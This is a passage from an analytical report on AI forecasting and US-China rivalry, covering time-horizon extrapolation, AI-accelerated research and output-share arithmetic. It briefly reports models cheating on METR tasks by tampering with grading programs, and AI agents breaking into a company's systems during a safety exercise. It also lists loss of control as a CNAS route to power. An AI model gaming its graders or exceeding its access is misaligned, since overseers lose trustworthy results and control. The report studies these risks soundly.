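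The gap in chips looks wider than the gap in models. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks China trails in AI but is close enough to believe it can catch up. Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind" in chips. He also said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chip they can buy under licence. Low orders could mean that China has enough chips of its own, or that its government would rather endure a shortage than depend on an American supplier. Bessent favours the second explanation, but the low orders are consistent with both.

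### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. The first two meetings produced agreements on trade and on better communication about AI risks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. After the September meeting, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

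The two governments described the agreement slightly differently. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports the White House account, in which the leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording. But the ministry confirmed the more important points: a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. Commitments that both governments report deserve more weight than those reported by only one.

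By that standard, the best-known result of the Shenzhen meeting is weak, because the accounts of what was agreed differ too much for anyone to judge in 2030 whether the agreement had held. Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview he said they had agreed that no "major military operation" should start without a human being involved. A drone that chose its own target in a battle already under way would break the first commitment but not the second. In the Chinese version, which Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) takes from the state news agency Xinhua, Xi called for AI to remain under human control, with no mention of armed forces. Trump said the two had agreed on the value of minimal safeguards but had not gone into definitions, according to *Trump a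 dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*, a Romanian report based on Reuters.

The incident channel is more concrete but still mostly undefined. Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other.

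The Hugging Face attack in July may have helped persuade the two governments to create the channel in September, and Triolo gives that kind of event as a likely trigger for an alert. But two CNAS researchers were already urging Trump to discuss military AI with Xi before the May summit, so the idea was circulating well before the attack.

The talks didn't stop the competition. BIS announced its rule on remote access four days before the Shenzhen meeting. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, and China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire at the end of the month, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. The record of 2026 supports the fairly modest conclusion that two rivals can set up talks about AI accidents while each tries to weaken the other's position in AI.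 Nobody outside the two governments has yet seen whether either would send a warning that embarrassed one of its own companies or revealed what its models could do.

### Which findings carry over

To apply these findings to more capable AI, a forecaster has to work out what causes each effect and whether progress would remove that cause. Some effects depend on a weakness in current systems, such as the need for human operators, which progress may eliminate. Others depend on more durable conditions, such as the low cost of copying software or the difficulty of making advanced chips. Effects that depend on institutions or personal relationships, such as a licensing office or a friendship between two presidents, may change at any time, regardless of the technology.

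The first kind can mislead, because the conclusion may reverse when the weakness goes. Ukraine has far fewer soldiers than Russia. AI helps it make up for this shortage, because an operator can learn to use a drone with AI guidance in between 30 minutes and a day, whereas flying one by hand takes long practice. But AI may favour states with small populations in this way only while drones need operators. If they needed none, the number of drones each side could build would matter much more, and the advantage would move to the state with more factories. In this war that might well be Russia, unless Ukraine's allies made up the difference.

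| Finding | What it depends on | What to expect from more capable AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI guidance helps Ukraine make up for a shortage of soldiers | Drones still need operators, which is a weakness | It reverses if drones need no operators, because the side that can build more of them gains |
| AI guidance spread from short-range to mid-range drones in about a year | Copying software is cheap, which is likely to last | It holds for AI that runs on cheap chips, but much less for AI that needs a large data centre |
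| The United States can restrict China's access to computing power | Advanced chips are hard to make, which may last for years, and officials enforce the rules, which depends on institutions | It holds until China can make enough good chips or Washington stops enforcing the rules |
| AI agents broke into a company's systems during a safety exercise | Developers control their agents poorly, which is a weakness | It fades if control improves faster than capability, and gets worse if it doesn't |
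| The United States and China agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents | Both governments want to, which depends on institutions | Higher stakes could make warnings more valuable or more revealing, so the direction is unclear |

The test works only if the forecaster has correctly identified the cause. If Ukrainian commanders keep people in charge of killing because they distrust the software, better software would end the practice. If they do it because their laws or their allies require it, the practice could continue long after the software became reliable. CSIS's interviews support both explanations. Officials gave ethical reasons for having humans make engagement decisions, but the technology was also not ready to make them. The alleged test near Chasiv Yar, if it happened, would count against the ethical explanation, at least for that unit.

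The chip finding matters most to the running question. Forethought guesses that a leader would need a well-coordinated effort to keep its technology from spreading, and the American effort in 2026 was not well coordinated. Washington licensed H200s for China, then tightened the rules on renting chips after an apparent dispute between departments. Meanwhile, Chinese developers were copying American models. This evidence should lower the probability of the second condition, that one state gets on course for more than half of world output, but only a little, because the controls were loose at a time when AI could not yet do most remote work. A government that expected to lose half the world's output through a leak would have a far stronger reason to prevent one.

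## Extrapolating capability trends

The running question depends first on whether AI able to do most remote work will exist by 2035. To answer that by extending a trend, forecasters choose a measure of what AI can do, fit a growth curve to its past values, extend the curve to a level that matters, and state how far off the resulting date could be. Most of the disagreement is about whether the measure will still be informative when the curve reaches that level.

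### Two measures of progress

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can. For most tasks, it takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. Each model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results, as it explains in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The curve has this form:

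p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person time t, and b measures how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50 per cent time horizon. The 80 per cent horizon is shorter than h. It is a quarter of h if b is 1, and a smaller fraction if b is less than 1.

A two-hour horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, not how long the model can work. Models usually finish these tasks several times faster than people. Solving a thousand one-hour problems wouldn't count as a thousand-hour task, because METR only counts work that people couldn't easily split into independent pieces.

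The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines more than fifty benchmarks. It jointly estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability, so it can still rank models that score near the maximum on one benchmark. On the scale that Globaia reproduces, the best score rose from 122 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 174 in late 2026. Epoch finds that the best score has risen linearly by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. Models that don't reason at length gained 6 points a year. Epoch moved the index to a new statistical model in November 2026, so comparing scores from different editions is unsafe.

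An ECI point has no everyday meaning, and nobody knows what a model with a score of 220 could do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam, a critic of these extrapolations, mentions a rule of thumb for converting the index into time horizons. Among the models METR tested, a gain of about five points corresponded to a doubling of the 80 per cent horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every four months. This agrees with recent estimates from METR's own data, but the rule comes from the same models, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation.

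Other measures can show a different trend. OpenAI has proposed tracking perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, after the first stage of training. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that on OpenAI's figures perplexity hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved quickly. A forecaster who extrapolated perplexity in 2025 would have predicted stagnation. But time horizons grew from minutes to hours between those two models, because developers were making their gains in later stages of training and by having models reason before answering.

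### Extending the curve to a working year

Suppose the level that matters is 2,000 hours, roughly what a full-time employee works in a year. The choice is somewhat arbitrary, but an AI that could complete year-long projects could probably take over a good deal of remote work. The number of doublings needed is:

log₂(2,000 / current horizon in hours)

Multiplying the number of doublings still needed by the doubling time gives the time until the horizon reaches 2,000 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50 per cent horizon of about 12 hours, so reaching 2,000 hours would take 7.4 doublings. The longest 80 per cent horizon on METR's chart in May 2026 was 3.1 hours, so reaching 2,000 hours at that success rate would take 9.3 doublings.

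The doubling time depends on which models the forecaster includes. METR (2026) estimated 196 days from all models since 2019 and 89 days from those since 2024. Later estimates are around four months.

| Starting point | Doublings needed | At 89 days each | At four months each | At 196 days each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours at 50% success, February 2026 | 7.4 | Late 2027 | Mid-2028 | Early 2030 |
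| 3.1 hours at 80% success, May 2026 | 9.3 | August 2028 | Mid-2029 | Spring 2031 |

Mistakes about today's horizon matter less than mistakes about the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that a systematic error in the human task times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the middle pace. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation of the analysis. However, one untested bias could change it more. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, those tasks would look shorter than they are.

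Assuming a doubling time of 196 days rather than 89 delays the projected date by more than two years. We can't settle that choice with statistics, because it depends on whether whatever sped up progress in 2024 will continue. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It rejects an S-shaped curve, which would level off, because it has seen no slowing. But the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so a good exponential fit is little help in predicting when growth might slow.

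### Tasks longer than anyone has tested

METR says its measurements are unreliable above 16 hours, and the 2,000-hour threshold is 125 times that. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the suite behind these figures would take a person eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for five of those and relied on estimates for the rest.

With so few long tasks, the result also depends on how METR scores cheating. Models sometimes pass a task without doing the work, for example by tampering with the program that marks it. METR uses software and human reviewers to look for such attempts, then rescores them. Suppose a model honestly solves a long task in two of six attempts, cheats in three and fails in one. Its success rate is 33 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 83 per cent if it counts as success, and 67 per cent if METR discards the attempts that involved cheating. A few such decisions could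 noticeably change a leading model's horizon.

Saturation makes this worse, because a model that passes nearly every task leaves few failures from which to estimate its horizon. METR (2026) noted that its results were becoming more sensitive to analysis choices for this reason. When it corrected a modelling mistake in March 2026, recent models' 50 per cent horizons fell by up to 20 per cent, while those of earlier models changed less. Even a 20 per cent fall would shift a forecast by only about six weeks, or a third of a doubling time.

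A more basic problem is that multiplying the time a task takes humans by the same factor may not always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data from 26 AI systems without assuming that it does. Difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the earlier growth in horizons may therefore have required little improvement in capability. Above 30 minutes, the relationship was close to the one METR assumes, which supports the assumption for tasks of a few hours but not for tasks of a few months.

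In November 2026, METR updated its tests with much longer and more open-ended tasks. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Gains still looked exponential on tasks that a computer can mark, but models did worse on work that required judgment. For instance, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

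### Test tasks and real work

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects to people sharing METR's chart as a sign that AI may soon replace much of the office workforce. METR itself says that an eight-hour horizon would not let AI automate every job. The people it times have no background in the project, like new hires, and an expert who knew the work might finish far sooner. The tasks also come with clear instructions and rarely involve dealing with other people. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and operating a computer. The trends were similar, but the horizons differed widely.

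AI companies have begun to publish results from their own work. By November 2026, OpenAI's agents were completing 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March, according to a Russian report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Success rates varied widely by type of work, with 79 per cent for monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent for writing code to run and serve models.

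Naam gets much shorter time horizons from the same kind of data by requiring 80 per cent success. He estimates the horizon on real work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. The ECI rule of thumb overestimates these figures by factors of 33 and 41. His numbers are compatible with OpenAI's because the success rate on real work seems to fall slowly as tasks get longer, so a model can complete nearly half of three-hour tasks and still fail at one in five short ones.

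Starting from 16 minutes in October 2026, AI would need 12.9 doublings to reach 2,000 hours. It would get there in early 2031 if each doubling took four months, and in late 2033 if each took 196 days. So even a 33-fold gap between tests and work wouldn't push the date past 2035 if real-work horizons doubled as fast as test horizons have. Naam's more damaging claim is that real-work horizons double more slowly than that. He finds that OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend implied.

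Four months is a short period, and OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the models improved. The data would understate progress if staff handed over harder tasks of the same length, and overstate it if they learned which tasks suited the agents. In a test outside OpenAI, described in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from her employer, Epoch. None of the models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch would expect of an employee.

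The running question also requires AI to cost no more than a person. In October 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used about $2,400 worth of agent time a day at the company's public prices, or $600,000 over 250 working days. The agents helped with the researcher's job rather than replacing the researcher, although some of the total was for agents working in parallel.

### Chips, power and money

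Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes an estimate that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of close to $40 billion a year. That spending has been quadrupling each year. At that pace, it would reach $160 billion a year in late 2027, $640 billion in late 2028, $2.6 trillion in late 2029 and over $10 trillion in late 2030, or about 8 per cent of current world output. Growth in spending will have to slow before then, unless AI has already made the world economy much larger.

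Construction may impose a limit sooner, since power stations, grid connections and chip factories take years to build. Better use of hardware offsets part of the shortage. Epoch estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

A slowdown would delay reaching a 2,000-hour horizon but not necessarily prevent it. If the 80 per cent horizon doubled every four months until the end of 2027 and every eight months after that, it would reach 2,000 hours in late 2030 instead of mid-2029.

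### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

All these dates would change if AI accelerated the research that improves it, and even a modest effect would compound. Suppose the 80 per cent horizon is 3.1 hours in May 2026 and the first doubling takes four months. If each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, the horizon reaches 2,000 hours in mid-2028. It reaches that length in early 2031 if each doubling instead takes 10 per cent more time because researchers have used up the easy ideas.

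The most direct evidence of acceleration comes from Anthropic. Four METR researchers studied the company's internal data for 11 weeks and published their findings on 5 November 2026. They estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's own version of the ECI (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). They were confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). They estimated that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but stressed the uncertainty of that figure (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026).

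METR also saw no significant bottleneck that would halt progress over the next 12 months. It had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the study, however, and said it wasn't confident, in passages quoted by thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors.)

A small experiment gives some support to the idea that better models make researchers faster. For METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers gave participants eight hours to speed up a program for training a model, and randomly assigned them to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those using Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, 1.8 times as fast. Random assignment makes the comparison much more trustworthy than a survey, but this was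 a pilot on one task, whose result can be measured simply by timing the program. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI classes GPT-6.2 Astra as its first released model to reach the "High" level for AI self-improvement in its safety framework.

Sceptics can't check most of the Anthropic evidence. The company redacted the majority of what METR considered most informative, saying it could help competitors. One sceptic quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) complained that the report "is missing too much". Even Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who finds the results alarming, called for far more concrete evidence.

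The part that Anthropic did publish can be interpreted in other ways. METR acknowledges that the index may overstate the improvement because it favours tasks that are easy to check. It also acknowledges that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look faster by comparison. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration. METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but companies also spend money on staff, data and experiments.

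Staff surveys are even weaker evidence. Anthropic employees using its best internal model estimated that they were about twelve times as productive, while the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. Both could be true if AI made 55 per cent of the work twelve times faster and left the rest unchanged, because the whole would then go twice as fast. The remaining 45 per cent, such as waiting for experiments or deciding what to try next, would then take up most of the time, so speeding up the AI's part further would hardly help. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, OpenAI's researchers still credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, although some of those working on the first stage of training had developed ideas jointly with an agent.

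The trend across all companies is the sceptics' best argument. Epoch finds steady growth of 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI's own version of the calculation gives 16.4 points a year since August 2025, neither of which is close to a doubling. Anthropic's acceleration becomes clear only when METR includes models that the company hasn't released, so the public index could show it late.

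AI has probably sped up research at Anthropic. It is much less certain that each improvement speeds up the next by enough to keep the process going. Even a one-off doubling of pace would matter a great deal. By the rule of thumb, 9.3 doublings of the horizon require about 47 ECI points, which would take 40 months at 14 points a year or 20 months at 28. Anyone will be able to check whether the whole industry has reached the faster pace, because released models should then gain far more than 14 points in 2027.

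### How earlier forecasts did

Expert panels have tended to underestimate benchmark scores. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, gave an average probability of 2.3 per cent, and AI experts gave 8.6 per cent. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated progress on three other tests.

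People closer to the AI labs have made the same mistake. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expected AI to speed up research by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and METR's own team did not expect a substantial speedup, according to thezvi.

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, initially overestimated the pace. When the team graded its predictions for 2025, measurable progress had gone at roughly two-thirds of the predicted speed. By November 2026, some people thought that progress had overtaken the scenario. The blogger thezvi puts the acceleration at Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario's timeline. Naam, however, calculates that the real research tasks AI could do were less than a hundredth as long as the scenario predicted. These assessments conflict less directly than they seem to, because one concerns how fast models improve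 on tests and the other how well they do ordinary work.

Crowd forecasts have also shifted abruptly. In April 2022, after several impressive new models came out, the median forecast for "weakly general" AI on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, moved from the early 2040s to the early 2030s within weeks. By July 2026, the median had moved to August 2028. Forecasters who already expected steady progress would have had little reason to revise by a decade when some of it arrived.

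This record suggests that trend lines predict test scores a year or two ahead better than unaided judgment does. It gives much less support to extending those lines by a decade, or to treating a predicted test score as a prediction about jobs.

### Dates for AGI

Kokotajlo now expects an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, in 2027, according to Mother Jones. Surveys of experts and superforecasters give dates around the middle of the century. Much of the gap comes from disagreement about how quickly AI will improve, but some comes from differing definitions.

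Metaculus collects forecasts for two AI milestones. For "weakly general" AI, a single system must pass a conversation test, do well on some standard exams and learn an old video game. The "first general AI system" must also perform tasks such as assembling a model car from instructions. In July 2026, the median forecast date for this second milestone was October 2032. A forecaster who expects rapid progress in software but slow progress in robotics could give very different dates for the two.

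*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) used a much stricter definition of AGI, which required AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047. The experts gave an 80 per cent chance that it would arrive before 2100, so their answers imply only about a 40 per cent chance by 2050.

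Small changes in wording can change a forecast by decades. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023. Their median forecast was 2047 for when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2116 for when it would be possible to automate every occupation fully. These answers are hard to reconcile, because an occupation is largely a collection of tasks. Many of the respondents probably hadn't thought carefully about either question.

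The condition in the running question is that AI can do most remote work competently, which is a far lower bar than beating excellent professionals in every occupation. Someone could accept 2050 for AGI as the institute defines it and still think the condition is more likely than not to be met by 2035. All the trend calculations reach 2,000 hours before 2035, even starting from 16 minutes at the slowest of the three paces. That makes the condition plausible, but AI that succeeds on long software projects may still lack the judgment and cooperation that much remote work requires.

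### What the curve leaves open

Even an exact forecast of what the best AI model will be able to do in every month until 2045 would not show who will own it. By Globaia's count, the record on Epoch's index changed hands between laboratories 12 times from GPT-4 to late 2026, and the index doesn't show which country will hold it next. Computing power is some guide. Epoch estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, which is in Tennessee. But export controls, theft or a better Chinese chip could change which country owns the best model without altering the capability trend.

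She also wouldn't know how quickly firms would adopt the model, or whether its owner would sell access to rivals or keep it for its own industries. She couldn't say whether a government that feared losing its second-strike capability would negotiate or build more missiles.

The same capability curve is consistent with a 2045 in which five large economies each run equally good AI of their own, and with one in which four of them rent it from the fifth. The fifth might approach half of world output if its AI did a large share of the others' work and they had no choice but to keep paying for it. If each economy ran its own AI, no state would necessarily come anywhere near that share.

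## Estimating how capability becomes national power

In the late nineteenth century, Germany had many of the best chemists, and its companies led the world in chemicals. The United States had fewer famous scientists, but it spread basic chemical processes through many industries and became the leading industrial power. A country that invents a technology may not gain the most power from it, because others may copy the invention or make better use of it.

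### Inventors and adopters

According to the leading-sector account, one tradition in political science, the country that invents a technology captures most of the gains. A country that is first in the most important new industries can sell what nobody else makes, and the profits pay for further innovation and for armies. *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner's summary that great powers became hegemons through "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors". Anyone who accepts this view should forecast national power in 2045 by asking which countries have the best AI laboratories and chip designers.

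Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that the country that spreads a general-purpose technology most widely gains most, because the combined productivity gain across many industries outweighs the profits of any one. Spreading the technology requires people who can adapt it to each industry, so Ding looks for a large supply of ordinary engineers and for schools and associations that keep producing them.

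Ding's cases come from three industrial revolutions. In the first, British trade associations supported a large class of mechanical and civil engineers and connected them with scientists and entrepreneurs, so machinery and factories spread quickly. In the second, the United States gained more from machine tools, which nearly every manufacturer could use, than Germany did from its lead in chemicals. In the third, Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, and on the leading-sector account, Japan should have overtaken the United States. But computers spread further and faster through American firms, and US productivity boomed in the 1990s. Ding expects the United States to benefit more than China from AI because its computer engineers are spread more widely through the economy.

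Britain is weak evidence for choosing between the two accounts, because it led in both inventing machines and using them. America's contests with Germany and Japan are more informative, but the United States also had a much larger population than either rival. It had about 97 million people in 1913 against Germany's 67 million, and twice as many as Japan in 1990. To overtake the American economy, Japan would have had to produce twice as much per person as the United States, however quickly its offices adopted computers. In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a set of reviews by Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025), David Kang argues that Japan was never likely to catch up but that China is. Population doesn't explain why American output per head also grew quickly, so this objection doesn't refute Ding's theory, but the three industrial revolutions support it less than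 they might seem to.

Other reviewers doubt that the theory can predict anything. Drezner points out that analysts have recognised general-purpose technologies only in retrospect. Wei and Solingen similarly object that Ding identifies the relevant institutions partly by looking at who succeeded. They also want more attention to governments that block a technology at home, as they say the Trump administration and Congress have done with renewable energy.

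Ding's theory also implies that a new technology takes a long time to affect productivity. Drezner objects that power would then start to shift decades before any government noticed. The delay is an equal problem for forecasts tied to a date. If AI able to do most remote work arrived in 2035 and took twenty years to spread, Ding could be right about which country would benefit, but a forecast that it would do so by 2045 would still be wrong.

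### What armed forces can absorb

An armed force has to pay for a new technology and reorganise itself to use it. *The Diffusion of Military Power* (Horowitz, 2010) bases adoption-capacity theory on these two requirements. The financial requirement depends on the cost of each unit and on whether civilian industry already makes something similar. The organisational requirement depends on how much the force would have to change its recruitment, training and methods. Horowitz expects forces to find change harder if they define their purpose narrowly, experiment little and have existed for a long time.

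An innovation that is expensive and disrupts existing habits should spread slowly, so the few forces that master it can stay ahead for years, whereas a cheap one that fits those habits should spread quickly and give nobody a lasting advantage. Low cost alone doesn't ensure adoption. Suicide bombing costs very little, but older militant groups such as the Provisional IRA didn't adopt it the way newer ones such as al-Qaeda did.

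The AI guidance modules in Ukraine are cheap and change little about the pilot's job, so the theory correctly predicts their rapid spread. AI that commanded thousands of drones at once might need a large data centre and would make many officers redundant, so few forces would adopt it soon. The strongest forces today could be among the slowest, as the Royal Navy was with carriers. The theory is less useful for judging whether AI could make reorganisation itself easier, for example by planning it and retraining staff.

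### Five routes from AGI to power

CNAS, in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), puts economic and military effects into one framework for the rivalry between the United States and China. It assumes that AGI, meaning AI with human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks, is imminent or already exists. AGI could then alter the balance of power by:

1. boosting economic growth and productive capacity
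2. giving a state more influence over what people around the world read and hear
3. providing new military capabilities
4. escaping control, or pursuing goals its makers didn't intend, on a large scale
5. changing politics as a consequence of its other effects

CNAS doesn't think any of this would happen automatically. AGI would have to do specific valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives. In some cases, turning AGI into power could prove unworkable.

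The constraints differ by route. Growth could stall for lack of electricity or factories. Propaganda stops persuading people if they distrust anything AI might have written, and a new weapon adds little if the enemy can still retaliate with nuclear missiles. Losing control of AI might hurt the leading country most, because its banks and power grid would rely on AI more than any other country's. Mass unemployment could bring to power a party that restricts AI, which would help any rival that didn't. Only growth directly increases a country's share of world output, and loss of control or mass unemployment could easily reduce it.

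In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) expects frequent accidents as firms connect unpredictable AI agents to complicated systems, so he focuses on the benefit that remains after subtracting the damage. For example, an early adopter that gains 10 per cent of its output from AI and loses 4 per cent to accidents would have a net gain of 6 per cent. A later adopter that gains 8 per cent and loses 1 per cent would do better, with a net gain of 7 per cent. Jackson's argument rests on hypothetical futures, since the incidents so far have been too small to show up in any country's growth rate.

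CNAS also distinguishes four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp of it, one has it and the other doesn't, and both have it. The third phase matters most to the running question because the leader can extend its lead then. This phase may be hard to date, since CNAS warns that AGI's arrival might be neither sudden nor observable. It may also be short, since the other state might copy the leader's AGI. CNAS advises Washington to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first, which makes sense only if copying is feasible.

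### How fast a country would have to grow

To move from a share s₀ of world output to a share s₁ in T years, a country needs a growth advantage over the rest of the world of:

(100 / T) × ln{ [s₁ / (1 − s₁)] / [s₀ / (1 − s₀)] }

The answer is in log points a year, which are close to percentage points when growth is slow. Each term in square brackets is the country's output divided by the combined output of all other countries. The United States produces 26 per cent of world output, so its ratio is 0.35. To reach half of world output, it has to raise that ratio to 1, a 2.85-fold increase. The natural logarithm of that increase is 1.046, so US output has to grow faster than the rest of the world's by 5.2 log points a year for 20 years, or by 10.5 a year for ten.

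The starting shares of 26 per cent for the United States and 17 per cent for China are reasonably well supported. The difference between them matches the gap that Statistics Times gives between the two economies, which is about 9 per cent of the IMF's world total. Forethought uses 25 per cent for the United States, which would raise the requirement over 20 years only from 5.2 to 5.5.

Few gaps in history are comparable. The British and American figures below come from Maddison's *The World Economy* (2001), which adjusts for differences in prices. The Chinese figures come from World Bank data at market exchange rates.

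| Rise in share of world output | Period | Growth above the rest of the world, log points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 3% to 9% | 1700–1870 | 0.7 |
| United States, 9% to 19% | 1870–1913 | 2.0 |
| China, 3.6% to 17% | 2000–2020 | 8.5 |
| United States, 26% to 50% | 20 years | 5.2 |
| United States, 26% to 50% | 10 years | 10.5 |
| China, 17% to 50% | 20 years | 7.9 |
| China, 17% to 50% | 10 years | 15.9 |

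China's recent rise shows that a large country can gain share at the required pace for two decades. But roughly a quarter of that gain came from a stronger yuan and rising Chinese prices, and much of the rest came from adopting technology that richer countries already had. A leader in AI would have to match that pace with technology nobody had used before. Britain and the United States led in new technology, but neither came near 5.2 log points.

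If the rest of the world grew by 3 per cent a year, the United States would need to grow by 8.5 per cent a year for 20 years. If little changed until 2035, when AI could do most remote work, it would need to grow by over 14 per cent a year for the next ten years.

### How one country could outgrow the rest

Wei and Solingen ask whether AI differs from earlier general-purpose technologies because it replaces workers. Forethought's argument depends on this being true, because in its account growth keeps accelerating only if output can buy more labour.

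Forethought illustrates this with a hyperbolic growth equation:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is a country's initial output and k is a constant. The growth rate is k times output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose one country has 60 units of output and the rest of the world has 40. If k is 0.001, they initially grow at 6 and 4 per cent a year. The country's share of world output rises from 60 per cent to 69 per cent after ten years and 86 per cent after fifteen. Under the equation, its output becomes infinite after about 16.7 years, so something must slow growth before then, but the equation can't show where growth would stop.

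A country needs more than half of world output before this process favours it over a rest of the world that trades freely. Forethought thinks the United States could reach that level because Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar increase would raise the American share to about 70 per cent. That figure makes sense only if American output rises eightfold relative to everyone else's, since eight times the current 25 per cent share would be 200 per cent. Maddison's estimates show an eightfold rise in Britain's share only when measured from around 1500. From 1700 to 1870, the share roughly tripled. The same change relative to other countries would take the United States from 25 per cent to just over half, but it took Britain 170 years.

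No country makes everything it needs, and advanced chips depend on suppliers all over the world. Forethought argues that a leader with more than half of world output could still withstand cutting off trade. It reasons that if output fell by two thirds everywhere, shares wouldn't change, and the leader could then pull ahead. This seems to overstate the leader's advantage, because other countries could go on trading with one another. If a country with 60 per cent of world output cut itself off and its output fell by two thirds, while output in the rest of the world fell by only one third, its share of world output would drop to 43 per cent.

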